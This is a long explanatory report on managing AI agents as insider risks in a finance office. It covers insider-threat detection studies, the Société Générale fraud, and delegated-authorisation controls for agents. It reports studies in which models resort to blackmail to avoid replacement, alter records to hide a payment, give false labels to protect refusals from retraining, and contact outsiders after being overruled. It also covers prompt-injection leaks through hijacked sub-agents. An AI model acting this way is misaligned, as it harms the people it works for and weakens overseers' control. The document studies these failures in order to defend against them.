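Flynt also notes that the releases contain no records from the central login services that many companies now use, no phone scams and no workplace chat. They are also fixed, so researchers can't generate a new company to see whether a method still works there. Flynt cites a comparison in which existing detectors averaged 0.99 on CERT data and 0.83 on a newer simulation, on a scale where 1 is perfect. High scores on CERT may therefore partly reflect how easy its insiders are to find.

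Accuracy, the share of all cases a detector classifies correctly, can also be misleading. If 5 of 4,000 users are malicious, a program that never flags anyone still classifies about 99.9% of them correctly.

### What detectors achieved in 2026

#### Requiring more than one kind of evidence

Kausar and colleagues tested their evidence gate on part of release 4.2, which covered 252 users and 76,622 user-days (a user-day is one user's activity on one day). Of those user-days, 966 were malicious. The evidence-gated version produced 6.32 false positives a day, compared with 79.72 for a simpler system of rules and thresholds.

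The simpler system is a weak comparison because it wrongly flagged roughly half of the user-days in the data, which average only about 153 per calendar day. Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector, produced 15.08 false positives a day and caught 90% of the malicious users. The evidence-gated version caught 81.4% of them, and the simpler system caught them all.

The published rates are consistent with 70 of the 252 users being malicious. If so, the gated system would have flagged 99 people over the whole period, 57 of them malicious and 42 innocent. It would have been right about 58% of the people it flagged, up from 11%, but that figure depends on more than a quarter of the users in the test being malicious. The system flagged 23% of the innocent users. At the same rates, a company with 5 malicious employees among 4,000 would get about 4 true alerts and 920 false ones. A real company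 would probably raise the threshold, and would then catch fewer insiders.

Waiting for more evidence also delays alerts. In a separate simulation of a 42-person organisation, Kausar and colleagues found that adding the gate and related filters cut false confirmed alerts from 49.3 per run to 0.2, but raised the average time to a confirmed alert from about 16 simulated steps to 53. They recommend blocking high-risk actions immediately and using the slower, confirmed alerts to guide investigations. A payment to the wrong account needs an immediate block because the money may be gone before a second piece of evidence appears.

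#### Catching insiders before the data leaves

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) measures how often a system can step in before an insider takes data out. It uses release 6.2, which has 4,000 users, 5 of them malicious. A committee of 25 detectors or reviewers recommends a response to each user's behaviour, from doing nothing to suspending access. The system follows the median recommendation in doubtful cases, so that a few faulty members can't decide the outcome, and the strictest one in high-risk cases.

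In its best result, with three faulty members, the system acted in time against 28.3% of malicious users and flagged 1.54% of innocent ones. That means between one and two insiders were stopped in time, while about 62 innocent people were flagged. With nine faulty members, the share stopped in time fell to 17.5%. A much higher threshold for suspicion removed most of the early warning, because too little evidence built up before the data left.

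Competing methods did worse, and one of them, a transformer model trained on the same data, missed every malicious user in the runs with three faulty members. But the comparison favours the new system, because the users' behaviour came from a simulator built on the paper's own theory of how insiders act. That theory also assumes malicious behaviour keeps producing evidence, but a patient insider who takes a little at a time could stay within the normal range.

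#### Language models as investigators

Flynt tested ten language models on a simulated company over 51 days. The models had 2,904 records, of which 106 showed misuse. Three employees were threats: one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious. The models first looked for suspicious employees in seven-day windows, then read each suspect's full record and gave a verdict. The main results cover the disgruntled and malicious employees, and all ten models identified both.

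Llama 3.3 70B got the same verdict score as seven other models, but only after investigating nearly the whole company. During a clean period before any misuse began, it wrongly picked out 39 of 48 innocent employees, while most of the models picked out 1.

In the hardest scenario, the malicious employee, Jax, made a scam phone call to a colleague, Chris. Seventeen minutes later, someone logged in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device at a residential address. All ten models connected the call to the login. Eight of them then classified Chris as suspicious or a likely threat, although he was the victim. The two that cleared him, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, detected that he was also working normally that day on his usual devices.

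The test covers only one simulated company, and newer models may do better. Still, the error is easy to make because the suspicious login was in Chris's name.

### Société Générale

Better detection would not have been enough at the French bank Société Générale, where Jérôme Kerviel worked as a trader. His desk was supposed to keep its net position within €125 million. From 2007 he bet tens of billions of euros on stock indexes and hid the bets by entering fictitious offsetting trades, which made his net position look small.

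Société Générale's internal inquiry, *Mission Green* (2008), found 947 of these fictitious trades. Kerviel often gave them start dates well in the future, because banks normally confirm such trades only a few days before they begin. He cancelled them before anyone confirmed them, and entered new ones. By 18 January 2008, his real position had reached €49 billion. The bank discovered it two days later and lost €6.4 billion closing it. The usual figure for the loss, €4.9 billion, subtracts the €1.5 billion he had secretly made in 2007.

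Unlike Leeson at Barings, Kerviel did not run the office that checked his trades. His trading assistant belonged to an independent division and was supposed to provide a first check on him. But the assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inquiry suspected the assistant of collusion but could not question him and left the matter to the courts.

The bank had plenty of warnings. *SocGen Pounded on Losses and Revelations* (2008), a press article, gives a count of 75 alerts from a preliminary report by a committee of the bank's board. Kerviel met questions with false answers, and he backed them up with forged emails on seven occasions. Other warnings got no serious response at all:

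- In July 2007, control staff asked the assistant about a discrepancy in the accounts. He asked Kerviel and passed on the explanation unchanged.
- The same month, a senior manager learned that Kerviel's main trading book had borrowed €500 million twice, an abnormally large amount, and did nothing.
- In November, the futures exchange Eurex wrote to the bank with questions. Kerviel's direct manager was the only one of his superiors who knew about the letters, and he gave them too little attention.
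- Kerviel declared €25 million in profits for 2007 from trading on the bank's own account. The strategy he was supposed to be using had earned about €3 million. Nobody above him ordered a detailed review.

According to the inquiry, the control staff rarely broke the bank's procedures, but they did not consistently look beyond what those procedures required. Kerviel's manager said he trusted his traders to answer questions. He checked the desk's net position, which the fictitious trades were meant to falsify. The inquiry concluded that the manager would have found the fraud if he had regularly looked at the database of individual trades.

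An alert should stay open until someone has checked the explanation against a source that the suspect doesn't control. If Ruth gets an alert about Tarn Packaging's new account number, she should phone the company on a number that Piotr couldn't have changed, even if he forwards her an email that appears to come from the supplier. She should also be able to see his earlier alerts and explanations. One strange borrowing might have an innocent cause, but Kerviel's superiors had the borrowings, the exchange's letters and the implausible profits to explain. Under a trust score like Kausar and colleagues', every false answer that the bank accepted would have made Kerviel harder to flag.

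The fraud was harder to spot at the time than it looks in hindsight. The inquiry covered the desk where the fraud happened, so it gives no count of similar alerts about honest traders. A bank might need far more investigators to examine every alert as thoroughly as Kerviel's alerts deserved.

### Privacy and trust

Monitoring works best when it collects a lot of data about people, and this collection is also the main objection to it. Gardner and colleagues suggest that employers could search email and chat logs for "concerning personality traits", and use performance reviews and background checks to build a picture of the whole person. Someone who agreed to use a company email account may not have expected their messages to be used to judge their personality. Most of the people monitored will be innocent, and so will most of those the company investigates. For example, an employee who works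 at night because she looks after a parent during the day may have to explain her family life to a security officer.

People who run insider-risk programmes reply that privacy also depends on security. The analyst who copied mortgage records every Sunday exposed at least 19,000 people to identity theft. Gardner and colleagues advise employers to involve their lawyers and privacy staff, tell employees about monitoring before it starts, and limit who can see the alerts. They add that companies under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may be unable to use data collected for one purpose for another, and should collect only what the programme needs.

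These limits are sensible, but they don't remove the conflict. Staff who are told about monitoring still have little choice, since few can refuse it and keep their jobs. An employer that draws on 40 sources will also find it hard to show that it collects only what is necessary, particularly when nobody knows in advance which source will expose the next insider. A narrower programme limited to payments and supplier records would be easier to defend than one that includes everybody's chats.

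Monitoring may also damage the loyalty it is supposed to protect. The early-detection study's model of insiders assumes that repeated interventions make a simulated employee feel worse off and more willing to take risks. This is plausible, but it isn't a finding. Gardner and colleagues recommend that employers also give people reasons to behave well, by treating them fairly and supporting them at work. They report that insider misbehaviour is less common where employees feel supported. This correlation doesn't prove that support prevents misbehaviour, but supporting staff has the advantage of not producing false alarms.

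## Which controls depend on human motives

Many of the controls that employers use depend on something people want, such as keeping a job or being thought honest. For example, treating employees well may make them less likely to steal, but a payment agent has no morale to improve. Before applying an employee control to an agent, a company should ask whether it works on people by limiting what they can do, changing what they want to do, or making them worse off if they misbehave.

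One way to tell whether a control depends on human motives is to imagine an employee who doesn't care about the rules, the company or prison. If the employee lacks permission to release payments, they still can't release one, so that control works regardless of motives. It should carry over to an agent with little change, as long as software outside the agent enforces it. A control that changes motives or makes misuse less worthwhile carries over only if agents respond to it much as people do.

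Some controls work in more than one way:

| Control | How it works on staff | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Selects people whose motives seem sound | Testing a model before giving it access |
| Training | Changes what people know and want to do | Retraining the model |
| Signed code of conduct | Changes what people want to do, and removes the excuse of ignorance | Rules in the agent's standing instructions |
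| Sanctions | Make misconduct costly | Revoking access, or replacing the model |
| Compulsory leave | Limits how long one person can hide a fraud | Giving the work to a different model for a while |
| Job rotation | Does the same, on a regular schedule | Switching models regularly |
| Channel for raising concerns | Makes misconduct riskier, and gives people with a grievance another outlet | A way to stop and refer the task to a person |

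### Sanctions

Punishment doesn't always deter people. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* quotes Mason Wilder, research director of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, as saying that fraudsters rarely stop until they face serious consequences. Some don't think losing a job is serious, because they can find another employer with the same weakness.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared punishment with prevention in a simulated town inhabited by agents running on Grok models. The agents could steal, punch, intimidate each other and set fire to buildings. Under strict prevention, software checked each action and refused the crimes, blocking 341 attempts across 18 runs. The absence of crime follows from the design, but the number of attempts shows that the limit worked without making the agents any less inclined to offend.

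Under punishment, agents could report a crime after it happened, and a proven report led to a sanction. When agents could file reports from anywhere in the town, 92% of reports were proven with a signed record of every action, compared with 42% with witnesses alone. Runs with the record had fewer crimes in four of five matched pairs, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

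One agent, whose prompt had encouraged it to offend, committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The finding is therefore largely about that agent, on one family of models. Hyland-Wood and his co-authors designed the technology that prevented crimes, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

Threatening an agent with a fine can even reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a printer toner supplier. The models' instructions included a state regulation that required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions also said that an audit was unlikely and that the fine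 was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models, including from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B.

The fine equalled the saving and an audit was unlikely, so breaking the rule saved money on average. People sometimes reason this way too. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study of daycare centres where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Five of the twelve models kept complying regardless of the fine, so a company would have to test its own models.

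Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether agents respond to punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Once players could punish each other, people's final contributions rose by about twelve tokens, while the agents' fell slightly. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime rates fell as the stated punishment grew more severe. But the models in that study were playing citizens of a country, and a model can probably reproduce what it has read about how people respond to the threat of prison without being deterred by punishment in its own work, such as handling invoices.

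Sanctions still matter for the people around an agent. Martin and Mercer suggest aiming deterrence at outsiders who might try to manipulate an AI system. Revoking an agent's access after a bad payment is also worthwhile, because it prevents further payments by that agent regardless of its motives.

### Vetting

Testing for misconduct is much easier with a model than with a job applicant. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, and it learned that an executive was about to replace it. It also found emails revealing the executive's affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. None of the models did so in a control version with no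 threat of replacement and no conflict of goals.

Tempting a model in a hundred test runs would be a thorough background check if the model behaved the same way outside the test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being evaluated. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs in which it said it was in a test. What a model writes about its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence that doesn't rely on such statements. When researchers suppressed a later model's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

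*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "agentic insider threat" for an agent that behaves correctly when evaluated and goes wrong only in deployment, so its conclusion that no evaluation before deployment can detect one is true by definition. Vetting can still reject models that misbehave during evaluation. Unlike an employee, who remains the same person after vetting, a model changes when the supplier updates it, so the finance office would need to repeat the vetting at every update.

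### Training and codes of conduct

Training can directly change how an AI agent makes decisions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of a set of tests that included blackmail. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

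In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation.

A zero blackmail rate in one artificial scenario is weak evidence about other kinds of misconduct. Lynch and colleagues tested a scenario closer to finance work, in which the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy up the company's records, which include a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models with a zero blackmail rate, altered records in a way that could hide evidence in 8 of 20 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, and DeepSeek V4 did every time. The researchers were looking for scenarios that produce failures, so these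 rates don't predict how often agents falsify accounts at work. They do show that a model that refuses to blackmail an executive can still help an executive cover up a payment.

The finance office can't retrain a commercial model in this way. It can train Ines to write clear instructions and give the agent written rules, which are the closest equivalent to a code of conduct. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, an accounting firm's summary of ACFE's 2026 figures, reports that the median loss from frauds committed by people was 50% lower at organisations with a formal code. But employers that write codes probably take other precautions too, so the code may not account for the whole difference.

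Experimental evidence suggests that written rules help with agents, but not enough. When Anthropic added instructions not to endanger people, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking secrets to a competitor, in a similar scenario, fell from 96% to 75%. Okamoto and colleagues found that a manager's request to save money could lead an agent to stop following a legal requirement.

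An agent can also follow a rule without serving its purpose. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), researchers told agents to request changes to other agents' resources only through an administrator. The direct requests stopped, but the agents that owned the resources still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel. Removing the channel, a limit rather than a rule, cut the rate of such favours from 86% to 20%.

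### A channel for raising concerns

Tips are the best-known way to detect fraud committed by people. Published figures suggest that employees' tips uncovered about 24% of detected cases. Brady Ware's *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights* overstates this share as 43%, since ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) attributes only 55% of tips to employees. Customers and suppliers provided almost a third of tips, so Tarn Packaging should also give them someone to call when a payment goes missing.

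For an agent, the more interesting use of a channel is to object to its own task. An agent that can stop and ask doesn't have to guess, give up or work around the problem. Lynch and colleagues tested a simple version of this by asking models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", but they told the models that this label would be used to train future AIs out of refusing. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases.

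The researchers then let the models decline to label a transcript, and wrong labels fell to between 4% and 27%. The Claude models mostly declined, and none gave the correct label, so the option to decline replaced false answers with missing ones. For a payment system, missing answers are better than false ones, provided that someone deals with them. Some models still gave a false label when they could have declined, so the option doesn't remove the motive.

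Much depends on what happens after the agent objects. In another scenario, an agent at a fictional AI company found evidence that a safety claim was misleading. It told colleagues and then the company's leaders, who told it to drop the matter. At first it accepted their decision. Later, after a colleague resigned and files disappeared, it tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, the agent helped a hesitant employee raise the issue with outsiders instead. The agent's concern was legitimate in the story, but the company had still lost control of confidential information.

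If the clerk's agent doubts Tarn Packaging's new account number, its objection should therefore pause the payment automatically and go to someone other than the person who gave the instruction for review. Otherwise Piotr could change the number, receive the agent's query and tell it to carry on. The agent should also be unable to pay while it waits, in case it doesn't accept the answer.

### Leave and rotation

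According to Porte Brown, organisations that rotate jobs and require holidays have median fraud losses 49% lower than others. ACFE lists refusal to take holidays as a warning sign, with a median loss of $250,000 in such cases, compared with $104,000 overall. These are only correlations, but they fit the usual reason for compulsory leave: someone else sees the books while the employee is away.

An agent doesn't need rest. Another copy of it would share its weaknesses and might inherit its memory files, including any false account number stored there. A useful replacement would be a different model with a clean memory and its own instructions. The finance office could run the replacement on last month's invoices and compare the results without stopping work, which is cheaper than sending Piotr away for two weeks.

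The labelling experiment gives some reason to replace an agent with one from another developer. All the refusals in the transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they could not decline, models from four other developers mislabelled these refusals in 1% to 14% of cases, far less often than the Claude models did. The researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the other models may have shared blind spots on other subjects. Otherwise, the case for rotating agents rests on an analogy with people.

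### Insiders or untrusted software

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, make the fullest case for managing agents as insiders. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well if "person" is replaced with "entity". They also argue that human insiders and AI systems vary in many of the same ways, such as how covertly they act. They recommend checks before an organisation trusts a system, supervision afterwards, and foundations for both, such as clear responsibility. A shorter version, RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, adds that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones. Martin and Mercer admit that the evidence on insider risk is "flimsy" for both people and AI systems.

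*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the risks from misaligned AI and human insiders "functionally indistinguishable" in sensitive government work. This reasonably describes the damage, since a leaked secret does the same harm whoever sent it, but it is a less convincing guide to controls because the evidence on sanctions suggests that agents and people can respond to them quite differently.

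The opposing view is that an agent is software an attacker may control, and that the security design should not rely on its good behaviour at all. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) propose that an agent must be unable to exceed the authority it was given, even if an attacker dictates everything the model writes. They built a program, separate from the model, that checks every action. Both work for VotalAI, which sells this kind of software. In a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent (an agent started by another agent to do part of its task) could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the program and all of them without it.

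The two views make different predictions. If agents resemble insiders, threats, conflicts and good reasons should change what they do. Anthropic's experiments support this. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs even when its replacement had the same goals, although Martin and Mercer had thought it unlikely that an AI system would turn hostile solely because it was about to be decommissioned. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the blackmail came from self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

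But some influences on an agent, such as the name it is given, have no parallel in people. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it.

If an agent is untrusted software, any control that works through the model should fail once an attacker controls the model. Training and written rules can't meet Dantuluri and Sundi's standard, however well they work on average. An external check can meet it, but blocks only actions the agent isn't authorized to take. An agent with permission to pay Tarn Packaging's invoices could still pay a false one.

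The two sides recommend much the same limits. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026), who runs Microsoft, describes models as insiders, on the grounds that any capable actor with access can make mistakes or be compromised. But the controls he wants don't require the model to have good intentions: limits on its access and actions that sit outside the model, records it can't alter, and a person who can stop it in the middle of a task.

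The disagreement is about how much to rely on controls that depend on motives. Removing an agent's permission to change bank details is safer than instructing it not to change them, because a hidden line in an invoice could override the instruction. But an overeager agent that is blocked may look for another password, and an agent that has learned to stop and ask is less likely to do so.

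## Giving the agent its own identity and a narrower grant

As long as Ines's agent uses her login, the company can't take a permission away from the agent without taking it from her too. Companies give agents access in four main ways, which differ in whose name appears in the records, how much the agent can do and how easily the company can revoke its access.

| Method | Name in the records | What the agent can do | How to cut it off |
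|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's password or open session | Ines | Everything Ines can do | Change her password and end her sessions |
| A key issued to Ines for use by programs | Ines, sometimes with the key's name | Everything Ines can do, unless the key has limits | Delete the key |
| A service account | The agent | Everything the account needs for all its users | Disable the account, which stops the agent for everyone |
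| Delegation | Ines and the agent | Only what the grant allows | Withdraw the grant |

A key is a long string of characters that lets a program act for Ines. She can delete it without disrupting her own work, and some services let her restrict it, for example to reading, but an agent that uses it is still impersonating her.

A service account belongs to a program, which causes problems when the program works for several people. If Ines and Piotr both use the invoice agent, its account needs the permissions of both. Ines could then ask it to change a supplier's bank details, which she normally can't do herself. The agent would be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and the log wouldn't show who gave the instruction. *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, also warns against sharing one service account among several agents, because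 investigators then can't tell the agents apart. It adds that an agent with its own account may still be able to switch to a role meant for people, and advises companies to block this across the organisation.

With delegation, the company can give the agent less authority than Ines has, for one task and for a few minutes.

### Exchanging Ines's token for a narrower one

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting a program use a service on someone's behalf. With the Token Exchange extension by Jones and colleagues, the invoice agent can get a delegated token in five steps:

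1. Ines signs in and receives a token that names her.
2. The agent signs in with its own credentials and receives a token that names it.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the company's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, and lists the service and permissions it wants.
4. The authorisation server checks both tokens and the company's rules, then issues a new token or refuses.
5. The agent presents the new token to the finance system.

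For the Tarn Packaging invoice, the new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | ines | The user whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` | invoice-agent | The agent |
| `aud` | finance-system | The service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | invoice.enter payment.release | The permissions |
| `exp` | 09:07 | The time the token expires |

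If the agent sends only Ines's token in step 3, the new token names only her, and the agent is impersonating her again. Ines's token can include another field, `may_act`, that names who may act for her, so the authorisation server can reject other agents. The server should also make the agent prove its identity, because otherwise anyone who steals Ines's token can exchange it for new tokens.

The agent should request a separate token for each service. A token that lists two services and two permissions gives both permissions at both services, so an agent that needs to read the invoice archive and write to the ledger could also write to the archive.

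Nothing in the example token limits the agent to Tarn Packaging. Ines may have authorised one payment of €18,400, but the finance system receives only the general permission `payment.release`. Zhou and Zhang describe the same loss with email: a user lets an agent send one summary to one person, and the credential the agent receives allows it to send any mail to anyone. The mail service can check that credential perfectly and still let the agent exceed what the user approved. Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this is that

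what the credentials and checks allow ⊆ what the approved policy allows

where ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. To meet it, the company could add the supplier, invoice number and amount to the token, provided that the finance system checks them. Or it could have another program check each request before it reaches the finance system.

### Four limits on the agent's authority

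The agent should be able to do only what four separate limits all allow:

effective authority = user's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task grant ∩ company policy

The symbol ∩ means the part that the sets have in common. The ceiling is the most this agent may ever do, whoever it works for. Suppose that Piotr is on leave again and Ines has his permissions as well as her own:

| Permission | Ines's rights | Agent's ceiling | Task grant | Company policy | Result |
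|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a supplier | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Enter an invoice | Yes | Yes | Tarn's invoice | Yes | Tarn's invoice |
| Approve a payment | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Release a payment | Yes | Yes | Tarn's invoice | Only to accounts on file for 30 days | Tarn's invoice, if the account has been on file for 30 days |

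Under these limits, the agent couldn't have produced the four lines in the log, because it can't change the account number or approve the payment. Even if Ines changed the number that morning, the agent would have to wait 30 days to release the money.

Red Hat, a software company, has built a demonstration of the rule using the first two limits. Bob may read finance and administration documents, and he uses a summarising agent that may read finance and engineering documents. The agent can read only finance and public documents for him, so he can open three documents himself but only two through the agent. Even an agent with access to every department can't show Bob a personnel document. The demonstration also refuses any request made without a user, which would stop a scheduled job unless the company named someone responsible for it.

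The company should recalculate the result both when it issues the token and when the agent acts. For example, Piotr might return at 09:04, when a token based on Ines's temporary permissions still has three minutes left.

### Passing part of a grant to a sub-agent

The invoice agent might start a sub-agent to read Tarn's PDF. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give precise rules for such a handoff. Each grant lists its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the destinations the data may go to, and how many further handoffs it allows. An agent can create a new grant from its own only if:

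- the new purpose falls within the old one
- the new grant adds no kinds of data, operations or destinations
- the new grant allows fewer further handoffs

The sub-agent only needs to read one PDF and send the text back. If the PDF contains a hidden instruction to release a payment, the sub-agent can try to follow it, but a program outside the model blocks the attempt. The program also blocks the sub-agent from starting another agent with wider permissions. But the sub-agent can still send back a false amount, and the invoice agent has permission to pay it.

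An agent can sometimes narrow a grant without the authorisation server. With macaroons, a token format, the agent adds a restriction such as "Tarn Packaging only" and computes a new signature from the restriction and the old signature. The sub-agent receives only the new signature. It can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove this one without the old signature.

Ordinary token exchange offers less protection when a task passes through several agents. A token can list the earlier agents in the chain, and Red Hat's demonstration uses everyone's permissions in its calculation. But the standard requires a service to base its decision on the current agent and the token's main fields, and to treat the earlier agents as background information. The authorisation server therefore has to narrow the permissions each time it issues a token, because a service that follows the standard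 won't narrow them later.

Several narrow grants can also add up to too much authority. Suppose the invoice agent starts two sub-agents and allows each to pay Tarn's invoice once. If both pay, neither has broken its own limit, but Tarn is paid twice and receives €36,800. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which a sub-agent reserves the payment before making it. Checking the record and reserving the payment have to happen in a single step, or both sub-agents could see that the payment is unreserved before either reserves it.

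Retries create a similar problem. After a timeout, a conventional program resends the request with the same ID, so the service can detect the duplicate. An agent may instead try a different approach, such as splitting a payment in two. The service then receives two new requests with nothing linking them to the first.

### Theft, expiry and revocation

Most tokens work for anyone who holds them, so it is safer to tie a token to the agent it was issued to. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token, and the agent's software proves with each request that it has the matching private key. A thief who copies the token from a log file can't use it without that key.

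This doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the agent through a hidden instruction, since the requests still come from the rightful holder with the right key. But a company can at least keep the token out of the model's reach, so that the agent can't send it to an attacker. Red Hat's agents never handle tokens, because the surrounding software does. AWS stores tokens for outside services in a vault, with separate entries for each agent and user.

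Short lifetimes limit the damage from theft, and they also matter when Ines changes her mind. Suppose she cancels the Tarn task at 09:03, while the sub-agent is waiting in a queue. In DelegateGuard, cancelling a grant also cancels every grant that came from it, so the sub-agent can do nothing when it resumes. DelegateGuard stopped the sub-agent in all five tests of this kind, while a simple list of permitted destinations let it continue in all of them.

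Token exchange gives no such guarantee. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. Revoking Ines's token may leave the agent's token working, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the agent's token until it expires at 09:07. The company also has to revoke any refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent's software could otherwise keep using to get new access tokens.

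A sub-agent may work for both Ines and Piotr. If Ines cancels a payment, that shouldn't interrupt the sub-agent's work for Piotr. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that keeps access to a shared agent open as long as at least one valid chain of grants still leads to it. The sub-agent's software then has to keep the two tasks separate, so that it doesn't complete Ines's cancelled payment under Piotr's grant.

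Revoking the agent's grant cannot recall a payment that the bank has already made. If the agent sent the request at 09:02 and never got a reply, revoking the grant prevents a retry but doesn't show whether Tarn received the money. The company has to ask the bank, and should treat the money as spent until it knows.

### What agent software does by default

Dantuluri and Sundi, whose broker appeared earlier as an example of treating agents as untrusted software, also checked how much protection common agent software provides. They set eight requirements:

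1. Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant, through every handoff.
2. Each handoff can only narrow the grant.
3. A stolen credential is useless to anyone but its rightful holder.
4. Credentials expire quickly.
5. Keys and other secrets change automatically.
6. Revocation quickly reaches every point that checks access.
7. A tamper-evident log connects every privileged action to its chain of grants.
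8. Software outside the model makes the access decisions.

The last matters most to Dantuluri and Sundi, because a hijacked model that controls access can simply let itself in.

They examined three toolkits for building agents, running LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They also read the authorisation rules in the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. By default, the three toolkits met none of the eight requirements. None of the toolkits claims to be an authorisation system, and developers can add the missing controls. Until they do, a company that connects one to its finance system gets no protection from the toolkit itself.

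MCP fully met only the requirement for short-lived credentials. It partly met some others and had no way to narrow a grant at each handoff. Its results for key changes, revocation and logging are less certain, because Dantuluri and Sundi graded MCP twice and gave different grades for these.

Their broker is about 160 lines long. For each tool call, it checks that the token's signature is valid, that nobody has revoked the token, that the right agent is using it, and that the action falls within its limits. As mentioned earlier, the broker cut the number of actions a hijacked sub-agent could take from 8,100 to an average of 1.5, measured over 2,000 random scenarios. It also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, and each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

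The cut in reach follows from how Dantuluri and Sundi set up the simulation, in which 8,100 is the size of the system and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks given to sub-agents. The experiment shows that the broker enforces narrow grants correctly and with little overhead, but not that a real company could write grants that narrow and still get its invoices paid. Dantuluri and Sundi didn't test the broker with a live model and have not yet connected it to any of the toolkits. They haven't released its code either, and their employer sells a product based on the same principles. The finding about the toolkits has some independent support, since an audit by Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

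Dantuluri and Sundi also report that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks. But the broker checks only the token and its limits, so it can block such an attack only when the requested action falls outside the grant.

### Misuse inside a narrow grant

DelegateGuard proves that this gap is unavoidable, in the case of leaks of secret data, for any monitor that ignores the content and amount of data and decides only by who is acting, the purpose, the kind of data, the operation, the destination and the chain of grants. Suppose such a monitor lets an agent send a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read. If the agent sends a secret instead and everything else stays the same, the monitor has the same information and must make the same decision, so outsiders can read the secret.

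Every payment carries a short reference that the recipient can read. An agent with permission to pay Tarn Packaging could write a competitor's prices in that reference, and a monitor that checked only the permission wouldn't detect this. A permission check also can't stop the agent from paying a false invoice, such as a bill from Tarn for boxes that never arrived.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the limit by running a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on five office workflows and attacking it with instructions hidden in what it read. Secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without a monitor and in 9 with DelegateGuard, which still let every unattacked run finish its task. All 9 leaks came from a code-review workflow whose agent was supposed to post public comments. The leak rate was 20% because one of the five workflows had a public destination. In separate attacks on three more workflows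 with public destinations, 36 of 84 succeeded. None succeeded when the researchers treated the same destinations as internal.

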